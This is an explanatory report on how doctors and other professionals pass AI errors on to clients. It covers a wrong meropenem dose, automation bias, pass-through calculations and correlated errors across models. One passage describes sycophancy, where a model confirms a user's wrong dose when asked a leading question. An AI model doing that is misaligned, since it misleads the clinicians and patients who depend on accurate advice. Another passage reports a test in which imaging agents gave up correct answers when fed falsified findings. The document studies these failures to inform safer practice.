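# Professional intermediaries as a channel through which AI errors reach the public

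## How AI output reaches clients through a professional

A professional intermediary is someone in a recognised role, with duties to a client, who consults an AI system and passes on the result. Doctors, financial advisers, teachers and lawyers all do this. Vaidya reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) that use among physicians surged this year. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language. Clients can therefore act on an LLM's output without using one themselves. If the output is wrong, the professional may catch the error or may pass it on in a doctor's opinion or a lawyer's letter, with nothing to show that it came from an AI system.

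### One wrong dose, from question to patient

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free LLM services three dosing questions between July and September 2025. One question was about dosing the antibiotic meropenem for an invented patient, a two-year-old girl weighing 10 kg who had kidney and liver failure and was on continuous dialysis at a high flow rate. The investigators, who included kidney specialists and pharmacists, had agreed on the right answer beforehand.

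One reply from Claude, Anthropic's model, correctly scaled the dialysis flow to the child's size (about 1,390 ml an hour) and applied standard equations for how fast the body clears the drug. It then gave a maintenance dose of 320–400 mg a day, with no step connecting it to the equations. The literature supports 80–120 mg per kilogram a day, or 800–1,200 mg for this child. The reply also restated its own dose as 13–17 mg per kilogram an hour, when the correct conversion is 1.3–1.7, so it contained two doses a factor of ten apart. The lower dose would undertreat the infection, and the higher one would have delivered more than 3,000 mg a day if anyone had entered it into a pump.

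Suppose an intensive-care doctor had asked this about a real child. She sees equations, a published model and a number, and as Hambrick and colleagues warn, equations look convincing to someone reading quickly. She orders 360 mg a day and tells the parents that their daughter is on an antibiotic, at a dose adjusted for the dialysis. The parents hear this from a specialist and have no reason to suspect that she consulted an AI. If the infection doesn't clear, the child is so ill that many things other than the dose could explain it.

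Caveats in an AI's answer can easily be lost when a professional passes the advice on. All 18 of Claude's answers in the study included some statement of uncertainty and advised measuring the drug level in the patient's blood, but whether a nurse or a parent hears about either depends on the doctor. Other models' answers contained fewer caveats for the doctor to pass on, and none of ChatGPT's 18 expressed any uncertainty. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that the share of AI answers with medical disclaimers fell from an average of 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025.

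The doctor had several chances to catch the mistake, most of them easy, while the parents had none. Dividing 360 by ten and then by 24 would have exposed the false conversion. Asking again in a new session would often have produced a different number; when investigators ran the same prompt three times in ChatGPT, the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by 469% on average. The doctor could also have checked the hospital's drug reference in a few clicks. A pharmacist might have queried the order, and a blood test might have revealed the low level a day or so later.

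These were free models from the summer of 2025, tested on only three questions, but dosing errors have not gone away. OpenEvidence, a search and decision-support tool built for clinicians, did best in that study, matching the literature 94% of the time. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested the same tool on other drug questions and found inaccuracies in both its answers and its summaries of sources (WHSLA, *Article of Interest*, 2026). UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes two of these errors: a dangerously high dose of a heart medication, and a summary of research that did not apply to the question asked, which was about miscarriage. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reported similar trouble with general-purpose models in October. That research came from Doximity,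 which was promoting its own dose checker, so it warrants some caution.

### Spoken advice, signed drafts and shared records

In the meropenem case, the doctor restated the model's advice in her own words. Only she saw both the model's answer and her version of it, so the best time to check was before she spoke. Any later check depends on whether the advice leads to something that another person handles.

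Hospital staff check for medication errors before they reach patients. *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, a study from before LLMs, counted 449 medication errors in a year of chemotherapy. Physicians, pharmacists and nurses intercepted 436 of them before anyone gave the drug. The count covers only errors that somebody noticed, so the true share intercepted may be lower. Pharmacists outside hospitals also check prescriptions. In *Details of oral anticancer drug prescription audits by community pharmacists*, 60 of 384 queries about prescriptions concerned a dosage error. These checks help protect patients from wrong doses in prescriptions, but do much less to protect them from wrong advice that a doctor gives in passing, such as that a tablet is fine with food. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* records ChatGPT making this mistake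 about an HIV drug that patients must take on an empty stomach.

Professionals often send AI text nearly unchanged under their own names, as a letter to a client, comments on an essay, or instructions for a patient going home. The signer can check the draft only by comparing it with the file, because a draft can read well and still omit something important. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* gives an example in which a physician's discharge instructions listed changes to six medicines, including two blood thinners and an order to stop atenolol. One model's version contained no medication instructions. A second, working from more detailed instructions, read well and kept the blood thinners and the new drug, metoprolol, but omitted the order to stop atenolol. Both drugs are beta blockers, so a patient who followed that letter might take two where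 the doctor meant one. A pharmacist or relative can at least question written instructions later.

Errors in records are harder to correct. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes the note, which the next doctor, an insurer or a court then reads as an account of what happened, though none of them was there. The clinician can correct the note that afternoon, and so can the patient if the clinic shares its notes, but after a few weeks neither remembers the consultation well enough. The Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a clinical pharmacist on a ward round who noticed two medicines on a patient's list with no apparent reason for them, and found that the patient was not taking either. The next day she found a second patient with four wrong entries. The report does not attribute these errors to AI, but she caught the first one because the drugs looked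 out of place, and errors in AI-written records may be harder to catch this way because an LLM's mistakes tend to look plausible.

Doctors use a single product, OpenEvidence, for clinical decisions, note-taking and drafting requests to insurers, according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy. A misreading in a clinical search can therefore end up in the doctor's notes and then in a letter to an insurer.

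Professionals passed on other people's mistakes long before AI. Ynetnews' *Israeli doctor uses AI to uncover deadly mistake in ‘Pediatricians' Bible’ textbook* describes a toddler who had an overdose of colchicine, a gout drug, and whose doctor then used AI to find a dangerously wrong dose in a leading paediatrics textbook. A textbook error is the same in every copy and one correction fixes it for all readers, whereas an LLM's wrong answer may exist only in one doctor's browser history.

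### Four professions compared

The table shows the general position, mostly in the United States. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in the client's interest.

| | Licence | Duty to the client | Who sees mistakes | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Required | Competent care; informed consent | Pharmacists, nurses, the next clinician | Hours for a toxic dose, years for a missed diagnosis |
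| Financial adviser | Registration or licence for regulated advice | Fiduciary duty for many, a looser best-interest rule for others | Compliance staff, regulators, sometimes the client | Months to decades |
| Teacher | Usual in public schools, often optional in private ones | Pupils' safety; courts rarely enforce a duty to teach well | Pupils, parents, later teachers, examiners | Days, or the next exam, or never |
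| Lawyer | Required | Competence, loyalty, confidentiality | Opponents and judges in litigation; often nobody for a contract or will | Weeks in court, years for a will |

The last two columns matter more than the first two for the spread of AI errors. An opposing lawyer has a financial reason to look up every case in a brief. Nobody is paid to look for mistakes in a worksheet, and a client whose savings grow by 4% a year cannot tell that sound advice would have made it 6%. This difference also biases the evidence, because a profession whose errors become public will look worse than one whose errors stay hidden, whatever the true error rates.

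### Terms for what goes wrong

Clinical decision support is software, with or without an LLM, that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. A familiar example is a pop-up in the health record that warns of a harmful interaction between two drugs.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough independent checking, as when a busy doctor copies a dose from the screen. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, draws on an older review of aviation, medicine and the military to explain the bias by limited attention, since people skip the check most readily when they have too much else to think about. Accuracy can make the bias worse because a tool that is nearly always right gives its users little reason to look for the exception, as Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) point out in *First, do NOHARM*.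 They add that models cannot reliably indicate the limits of their knowledge, yet developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it.

A professional who acts on wrong automated advice commits an error of commission. Sleep Review's *Top health tech hazards 2026* gives an example from ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, in which a chatbot's answer approved placing the return electrode of an electrosurgical device over the patient's shoulder blade. A nurse who followed it would have put the patient at risk of burns. A professional who misses a problem because the system did not flag it commits an error of omission. ChatGPT's answer to a question about a missed dose of the HIV drug Biktarvy was to take it as soon as possible, without the 18-hour limit that applies. A clinician who repeats this answer leaves out the limit too.

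Researchers also divide faults in the AI's output into errors of commission and errors of omission, and omissions are the bigger problem. Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on 100 cases drawn from doctors' real written requests for a specialist's advice. Following the recommendations directly carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, against 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) found the same pattern, with GPT-5.2 averaging 0.09 for harm by commission, on a scale that runs to 3, and 1.13 for harm by omission. Omissions are harder for a professional to catch, because an expert can see a wrong recommendation on the page but must already have a missing one in mind to notice its absence.

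Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong. For example, a model might confirm a wrong dose when a doctor types "40 mg is right for her, isn't it?" The kind of help a professional asks for can also change the answer. Okumura gave four recent models business statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. At least 91.7% of each model's answers avoided a causal claim and explained why when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, compared with between 6.7% and 18.3% when it called for practical advice. A one-sentence request to reconsider restored the caution in most cases. The scenarios were about companies adopting AI, so the figures may not apply to a clinic, but professionals routinely ask for practical advice, such as what to tell a client.

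The standard of care is the level of skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable member of the profession. A paediatrician who orders a drug dosed by weight without finding out the child's weight falls below this standard.

### Why clients cannot do the checking

People go to professionals because they cannot judge the advice themselves, so they decide whether to trust it by judging the professional. A patient who cannot tell whether a dose of meropenem is right, for example, depends on the doctor to know. US product law relies on the same arrangement in the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug maker meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor.

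Clients can judge an adviser reliably only if they can see the adviser's mistakes. Kim, Draper and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 77 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. Some advisers worked alone and some with an AI checker, some made a mistake that the AI caught, and every participant ended up with a valid schedule. Perceived expertise and willingness to return were measurably lower only for the adviser who made a mistake and then asked the AI to check the schedule. Among advisers who made no mistake, using AI made no detectable difference, though a study this small could miss a modest one. Participants knew about the mistakes because the script displayed them. On the ward, nobody shows the parents the doctor's mistakes, so their trust in the doctor doesn't change.

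People already believe chatbots, so it is unclear how much more convincing a professional makes an AI error. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites an experiment in which lay participants could not reliably tell low-accuracy AI answers from physicians' answers, and found both about equally trustworthy. If that holds generally, a doctor who repeats an AI error adds little to its credibility, because the patient would have believed it anyway.

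A doctor can spot AI errors that a patient would miss. In The Washington Post's *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, the physician Robert Wachter graded 12 of ChatGPT's answers, giving four full marks and failing four others. He observed that the dangerous answers would not sound risky to a non-doctor. He also admitted that he would have got one question wrong himself, about an uncommon liver problem, which ChatGPT answered well. But he was looking for errors, which is a different frame of mind from trying to get through a clinic. Hambrick and colleagues also worry that LLMs appeal most where specialists are scarce, because those places are the least equipped to notice a subtle mistake.

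Clients who use AI without a professional also face risks. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots underestimated the seriousness of 52% of emergency cases. A doctor may recognise such mistakes, and knows which details to include in the question. But professionals can also reject good advice. In Wu and colleagues' randomised trial with 101 physicians, AI help improved the physicians' plans, though they often left out sound recommendations from the model.

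Much of the public argument is about whether AI or professionals know more. In October 2026, the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to portrayals of AI as smarter than physicians, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions (Littrell, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, 2026). A client whose adviser consults a model gets advice that draws on both, and usually cannot tell how much came from each. For that client, the question is whether going through a professional, rather than asking the model directly, removes errors or makes them more believable. The same doctor can do both, by catching most of a model's mistakes while patients act without hesitation on the few that the doctor misses.

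## When a professional filters errors and when a professional spreads them

Whether a professional protects clients from AI errors depends on how many errors the professional removes and how much more readily clients act on advice from a person they trust. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how the two trade off.

### The pass-through rate

Let w be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, and q the share of those cases that the professional would get right alone. Knowing the right answer isn't enough, because she may abandon it when she sees the AI's. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the term relative self-reliance, here s, for how often people keep a correct first answer when the AI's advice is wrong. The professional therefore corrects a wrong output with probability q × s. If the cases that both get wrong stay wrong, the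 pass-through rate, meaning the share of the AI's wrong outputs that are still wrong when she hands them to the client, is

1 − qs

The assumption about shared errors looks reasonable. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, an LLM and most of the physicians in both groups tested got the same four of 40 cases wrong. After using the LLM, most of the physicians in both groups still got three wrong.

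If w = 0.1, q = 0.6 and s = 0.65, the AI gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The professional would have got 60 of those 100 right alone, but she keeps only 39 of those right answers. The client gets wrong answers to the other 61 of the 100 questions, so the pass-through rate is 0.61.

The number of errors clients act on also depends on uptake, the share of advice received that they act on. Suppose clients act on 90% of what the professional tells them but only 60% of what an AI tells them directly. Of every 100 AI errors, they then act on about 55 with the professional and 60 without her. She removes 39% of the errors, but her authority makes clients more likely to act on the rest, which cancels most of the benefit. If she defers more, with s = 0.35, she corrects only 21 errors and clients act on about 71, or 11 more than if they had used the AI directly.

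The professional reduces harm from AI errors only if

1 − qs < direct uptake ÷ relayed uptake

Here the right-hand side is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 0.67, so qs must be above one third. With q = 0.6, that means s must be above about 0.56. The AI's error rate w does not appear in the condition because a more accurate AI reduces errors equally on both routes. Since s cannot exceed 1, a professional whose q is below one third cannot meet the condition even if she never gives up a right answer.

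The ratio of the two uptakes is the least certain part. If people generally trust AI answers as much as physicians' answers, as lay participants did in the experiment described earlier, the ratio is close to 1 and any correction is a gain. Uptake is also usually partial. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees saw an AI's suggestion for a pension portfolio. The 81% who revised their own portfolios adopted only about half of the suggested change.

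### Errors the professional adds

The pass-through rate covers only questions the AI got wrong, but a professional can also reject correct advice. Of the questions the AI gets right, let q′ be the share she would also get right alone. Let r be her relative AI reliance, or how often she adopts correct AI advice when her own first answer was wrong. With q′ = 0.75 and r = 0.65, and assuming she keeps her answer whenever she and the AI are both right, the wrong answers per 1,000 questions are as follows.

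| | AI alone | Professional alone | Professional with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions the AI gets wrong | 100 | 40 | 61 |
| 900 questions the AI gets right | 0 | 225 | 79 |
| Total wrong | 100 (10%) | 265 (26.5%) | 140 (14%) |

The pair's error rate is w(1 − qs) + (1 − w)(1 − q′)(1 − r). The two reliance rates of 0.65 are close to the 64.6% and 64.3% that Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured in 46 physicians (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*).

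With the AI's advice, the professional corrects 146 of her mistakes and abandons 21 right answers, which nearly halves her error rate. The AI alone would still have been more accurate, because she removes 39 of its errors and adds 79 of her own. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) analyze yes-or-no decisions in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Their equations imply that a person improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right, and in this example only a third are. They also prove that a person who follows a 90% accurate AI less than 80% of the time cannot beat it, however well she chooses when to disagree.

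The professional could close the gap by accepting good advice more often. With s still at 0.65, the pair would match the AI's error rate once r reached about 0.83. Holding on to right answers more often would not be enough, since the pair would get 119 questions wrong even if she never gave one up (s = 1). The pair would do even worse relative to a more accurate AI. If the AI were wrong on only 2% of questions and nothing else changed, she would remove about 8 errors and add 86.

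Trials have found the same ordering. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with an LLM and 74% for those without it, while the LLM alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. That LLM is now old, and the result is not universal. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) meta-analysed studies that compared all three arrangements. They concluded that people with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, though they may have done so in some studies.

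Even when the professional is less accurate than the AI, a client may be better off seeing the professional, because clients are more likely to act on the professional's answers, including the right ones. In the example, clients act on 126 wrong answers through the professional and 60 directly, but on 774 right answers rather than 540. The professional is the better route unless acting on a wrong answer does more than about three and a half times as much harm as acting on a right one does good. That may well be the case for a dose of a toxic drug, but it probably isn't for advice to start saving for retirement. For clients who would have seen the professional anyway, the AI is an improvement, since without it they would have acted on 239 wrong answers rather than 126.

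### Measuring reliance

To measure s and r, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each person decide, see the AI's advice, and decide again. They leave out every case where the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This also leaves out the mistakes that the person and the AI share.

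Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 200 online participants who had to spot fake hotel reviews. They chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation kept their right answers 72% of the time when the AI was wrong, but adopted its advice only 30% of the time when they were wrong and it was right. Although they resisted bad advice fairly well, their accuracy slipped from 55.5% to 53.9%.

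In that paper, reliance is "appropriate" only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The professional in the worked example doesn't meet this standard, since 14% is worse than 10%. Later work uses the label more loosely. Chanda and colleagues place their physicians in the "appropriate-reliance quadrant" of a chart of the two rates, although their counts imply that the AI alone would have been right more often than the physicians using it.

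The bigger difficulty is that many decisions outside the laboratory involve no separate human judgement before the AI comes in, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. A lawyer who opens a chatbot before thinking about the question never forms a first answer, so her employer cannot calculate q or s from her work.

### Errors the professional shares with the AI

Training can teach a professional to trust her own judgement, which may raise s. Raising q is harder, because q depends on what she knows in the cases where the AI fails. If her errors were independent of the AI's, q would equal her accuracy in all other cases. In the example, q is 0.6 and her accuracy in the other cases is 0.75, so her mistakes tend to fall on the same questions as the AI's.

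Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the standard formula for two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂, whose errors have correlation ρ:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 26.5%, independent errors would overlap on about 27 of 1,000 questions. The example has 40 overlaps, which requires a correlation of only 0.1.

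Some overlap is to be expected. Ambiguous cases are hard for everyone, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) suggests that an LLM that learned medicine from human writing may have picked up the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Omissions are the harder kind of error to catch, so they probably lower q further.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available measurement of q. It compared physicians with five LLMs on 2,133 written cases. When an LLM left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, compared with about half the time across all cases. The one-third threshold in the worked example falls within that range. With q = 0.35 and s = 0.65, clients would act on about 70 errors if they went through the professional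 and 60 if they used the AI directly. The LLMs were GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Today's systems fail on fewer cases, and perhaps on different ones, so q could be higher or lower for them.

Zöller and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same data. Physicians supplied a good share of the diagnoses that the LLMs missed, and adding even one physician to an LLM improved the combined answer. But a program combined the answers, and the physicians never saw what the LLMs proposed, so they couldn't give up a right answer in deference to an LLM. The gain is therefore what q makes possible before any deference reduces it.

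Consulting the AI can itself lower q. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases, in which an LLM repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after her and 3% of the time when it answered first. If a clinician includes her suspected diagnosis in the question, more of the AI's errors will occur in cases she has already got wrong.

They recommend that hospitals measure the overlap in errors before adopting a tool, by recording the clinician's unaided answer and the AI's on the same cases. Two AI systems can both be 90% accurate even if one makes the same errors as the clinicians and the other catches what they miss. But the measurement takes many cases. Under the pass mark in their worked example, a clinician and an AI with completely unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

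### One AI behind many professionals

A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask another doctor. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* notes that second opinions improve precision when doctors reach them independently. But two doctors who consult the same AI are not independent. The next table extends the invented numbers to two equally skilled doctors and counts the cases per 1,000 in which neither gives the right answer. It assumes that the AI gives both doctors the same answer and that, within each row, one doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the other's.

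| | Neither uses AI | One uses AI | Both use the same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases the AI gets wrong | 16 | 24 | 37 |
| 900 cases the AI gets right | 56 | 20 | 7 |
| Total | 72 | 44 | 44 |

Two doctors who use the same AI do better than two who don't. But if the first doctor already uses it, the second doctor's use adds nothing, even though it cuts her own error rate from 26.5% to 14%, because it also makes her judgment less independent of the first doctor's. Most of the remaining failures are now cases in which the AI misled or failed to help both doctors. They may well give the patient the same wrong answer, and he will take their agreement as confirmation.

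The assumption that answers are identical doesn't hold for some errors. ChatGPT's meropenem doses varied widely between runs of the same prompt, so a second doctor might well have seen a different number. The table better fits misconceptions that the model repeats consistently.

Switching to another company's AI gives limited protection against errors, because different LLMs often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two LLMs both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate LLMs had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the LLMs that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority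 vote of 15 LLMs was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single LLM's 90.5%, although at least one LLM answered correctly on 98.4%.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real patient cases, nearly all with imaging. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, often by missing the same finding in the same image. The investigators had chosen cases they expected AI to fail, so this is weak evidence of how often systems fail together in ordinary practice. But pairs of systems had the same pass-or-fail result 74% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if their failures were unrelated.

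On other material, LLMs rarely all fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 17 LLMs in one comparison failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, but that the 52 LLMs tested on 130 graduate-level science questions never all failed the same one. A professional who consults several systems will therefore often have the right answer among their responses, but whether she recognises it depends on what she knows herself.

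Economists call reliance on one shared algorithm monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can do best for itself by choosing the algorithm, yet the two firms can end up with worse hires overall than if both had used their own judgement. When both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the algorithm's runner-up instead of judging the remaining candidates independently.

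The theorem depends on competition for candidates, so it does not carry over directly to medicine, where treating one patient correctly does not prevent another from being treated correctly. A reply, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), also shows that the loss in a hiring market is limited and concludes that it does not seem to be a grave risk there. The incentive does carry over to medicine, because each doctor has a good reason to consult the most accurate AI. If doctors all consult the same one, patients lose an independent second opinion.

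## What wrong AI advice does to clinicians' decisions in experiments

The pass-through rate depends on what professionals do when the AI is wrong, but in ordinary work nobody knows at the time which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore give clinicians test cases with known answers, along with AI advice that is correct for some cases and deliberately wrong for others. They then compare the clinicians' accuracy with that of a group that had correct advice or none.

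The measured effect of wrong advice depends on the comparison group. Comparing clinicians who received wrong advice with clinicians who received none shows how much harm the advice did. Comparing them with clinicians who received correct advice gives a larger difference, because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. Some researchers instead count how often clinicians agree with wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast imaging simulation study, defined automation bias as a trainee's answer matching the AI's wrong suggestion. This measure includes mistakes the trainee would have made without the AI.

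### Mammograms, X-rays and brain scans

Research on automation bias in medicine is older than LLMs, and Goddard and colleagues reviewed it in 2012. Some of the early evidence came from computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which the software raised the share of cancers that the weakest readers found by 1.6 percentage points and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best. The best readers had little to gain from correct marks, which may be why the software made them worse overall.

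In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues tested whether labelling advice as an AI's changes how physicians respond to it. They showed chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses to radiologists and to internal and emergency medicine physicians. Humans had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's and the rest as a fellow radiologist's. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, and physicians with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

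In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell from its baseline to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The team concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

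Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found the largest effect. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The figures in the first two columns come from the account in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review.

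| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Pass-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

In the previous section's worked example, which used invented numbers, going through a professional reduced harm only if the pass-through rate was below 67%. Only the very experienced radiologists would have met that threshold. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who looked only at those cases would not have seen how differently they handled wrong ones.

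*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also found that experience helped. In this study, the AI sometimes marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated such scans unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only 7 times out of 30 with the AI's false finding on the screen. Very experienced readers rated them unremarkable 19 times out of 30 both with and without it. The study had only nine readers, so the evidence for this apparent protective effect of experience comes from very few people.

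### A trial with doctors trained to evaluate AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan that ran from June to August 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the doctors could consult unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

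Three physicians then scored each answer without knowing which group it came from, judging the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with the unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with the flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

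These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half the cases had no planted error in either group. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. Under the same assumption, doctors put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, which makes the pass-through rate about 38%, including doctors who never looked at the recommendations. If those doctors were unaffected, the gap among those who did look would be about 40 points. But the two groups may not have done equally well on the cases without planted errors, since a doctor who spots one bad recommendation may stop trusting the good ones too.

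The course did not stop the errors from doing harm. Whether it reduced the harm is unknown, because all the doctors in the trial had taken it. The same team has since tested a behavioural nudge as a further protection.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would have had this effect. On this view, the trial showed that bad advice misleads doctors, which nobody doubted, but did not isolate an effect of automation. The trial cannot test this objection because both groups had AI advice.

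A third group of doctors could see the same wrong recommendations, with the same wording and on the same screen, but attributed to a human specialist. If they did just as badly as the doctors given AI advice, the problem would be trust in advice generally. If they did better, doctors would be giving AI undue credit. A fourth group with no advice would show whether the wrong recommendations made doctors perform worse than they would alone, or only worse than they would with good advice.

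Experiments that compare advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from a specialist should change only the label. In an experiment on AI agents, Roy and colleagues changed both the supposed source of a false finding and the way it reached the agent. The strongest agent gave up a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding appeared as a radiologist's remark and in 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool, but the researchers could not tell which change caused the difference.

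Gaube and colleagues kept the advice the same and varied its label, and their result supports the objection. But humans wrote that advice, and an LLM can produce fluent, confident reasoning for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such reasoning makes automation bias more likely, but identified no study that tested this directly.

The objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the risk to patients. If wrong AI advice leads to a misdiagnosis, the patient is harmed just as much even if a colleague's mistake would have misled the doctor too. But if doctors defer too readily to advice of every kind, a course about LLMs addresses only part of the problem.

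### Learning from patients' outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on whether doctors learn to distrust an AI once they see it fail. The experiments included a total of 223 physicians recruited online.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give an experimental drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of label.

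The 105 physicians in that experiment gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. Their average rating for the patients with the less favourable label was therefore about right, yet they had left 13 of those 30 patients untreated, compared with about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients. At these recovery rates, that difference means about five fewer recoveries.

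In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The label partly shaped the evidence that the physicians saw. On average they treated 23 or 24 of the "highly sensitive" patients, which left only six or seven untreated for comparison, and about 16 of the treated patients recovered. They had plenty of untreated patients for comparison in the "less sensitive" group, where they left about 19 untreated. About 13 of those recovered anyway, and the physicians still rated the drug at 47.

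That last mistake probably has little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people credited useless treatments when many patients recovered on their own. The AI's label added the 20-point gap between two identical groups of patients.

The objection to the Qazi trial also applies here, since every physician saw labels attributed to an AI. The results had the same pattern in the team's earlier experiments with members of the public, where the instructions did not present the classification as an AI's. In the first experiment with physicians, their general attitude to AI and how reliable they thought this one was had no detectable effect on whom they treated.

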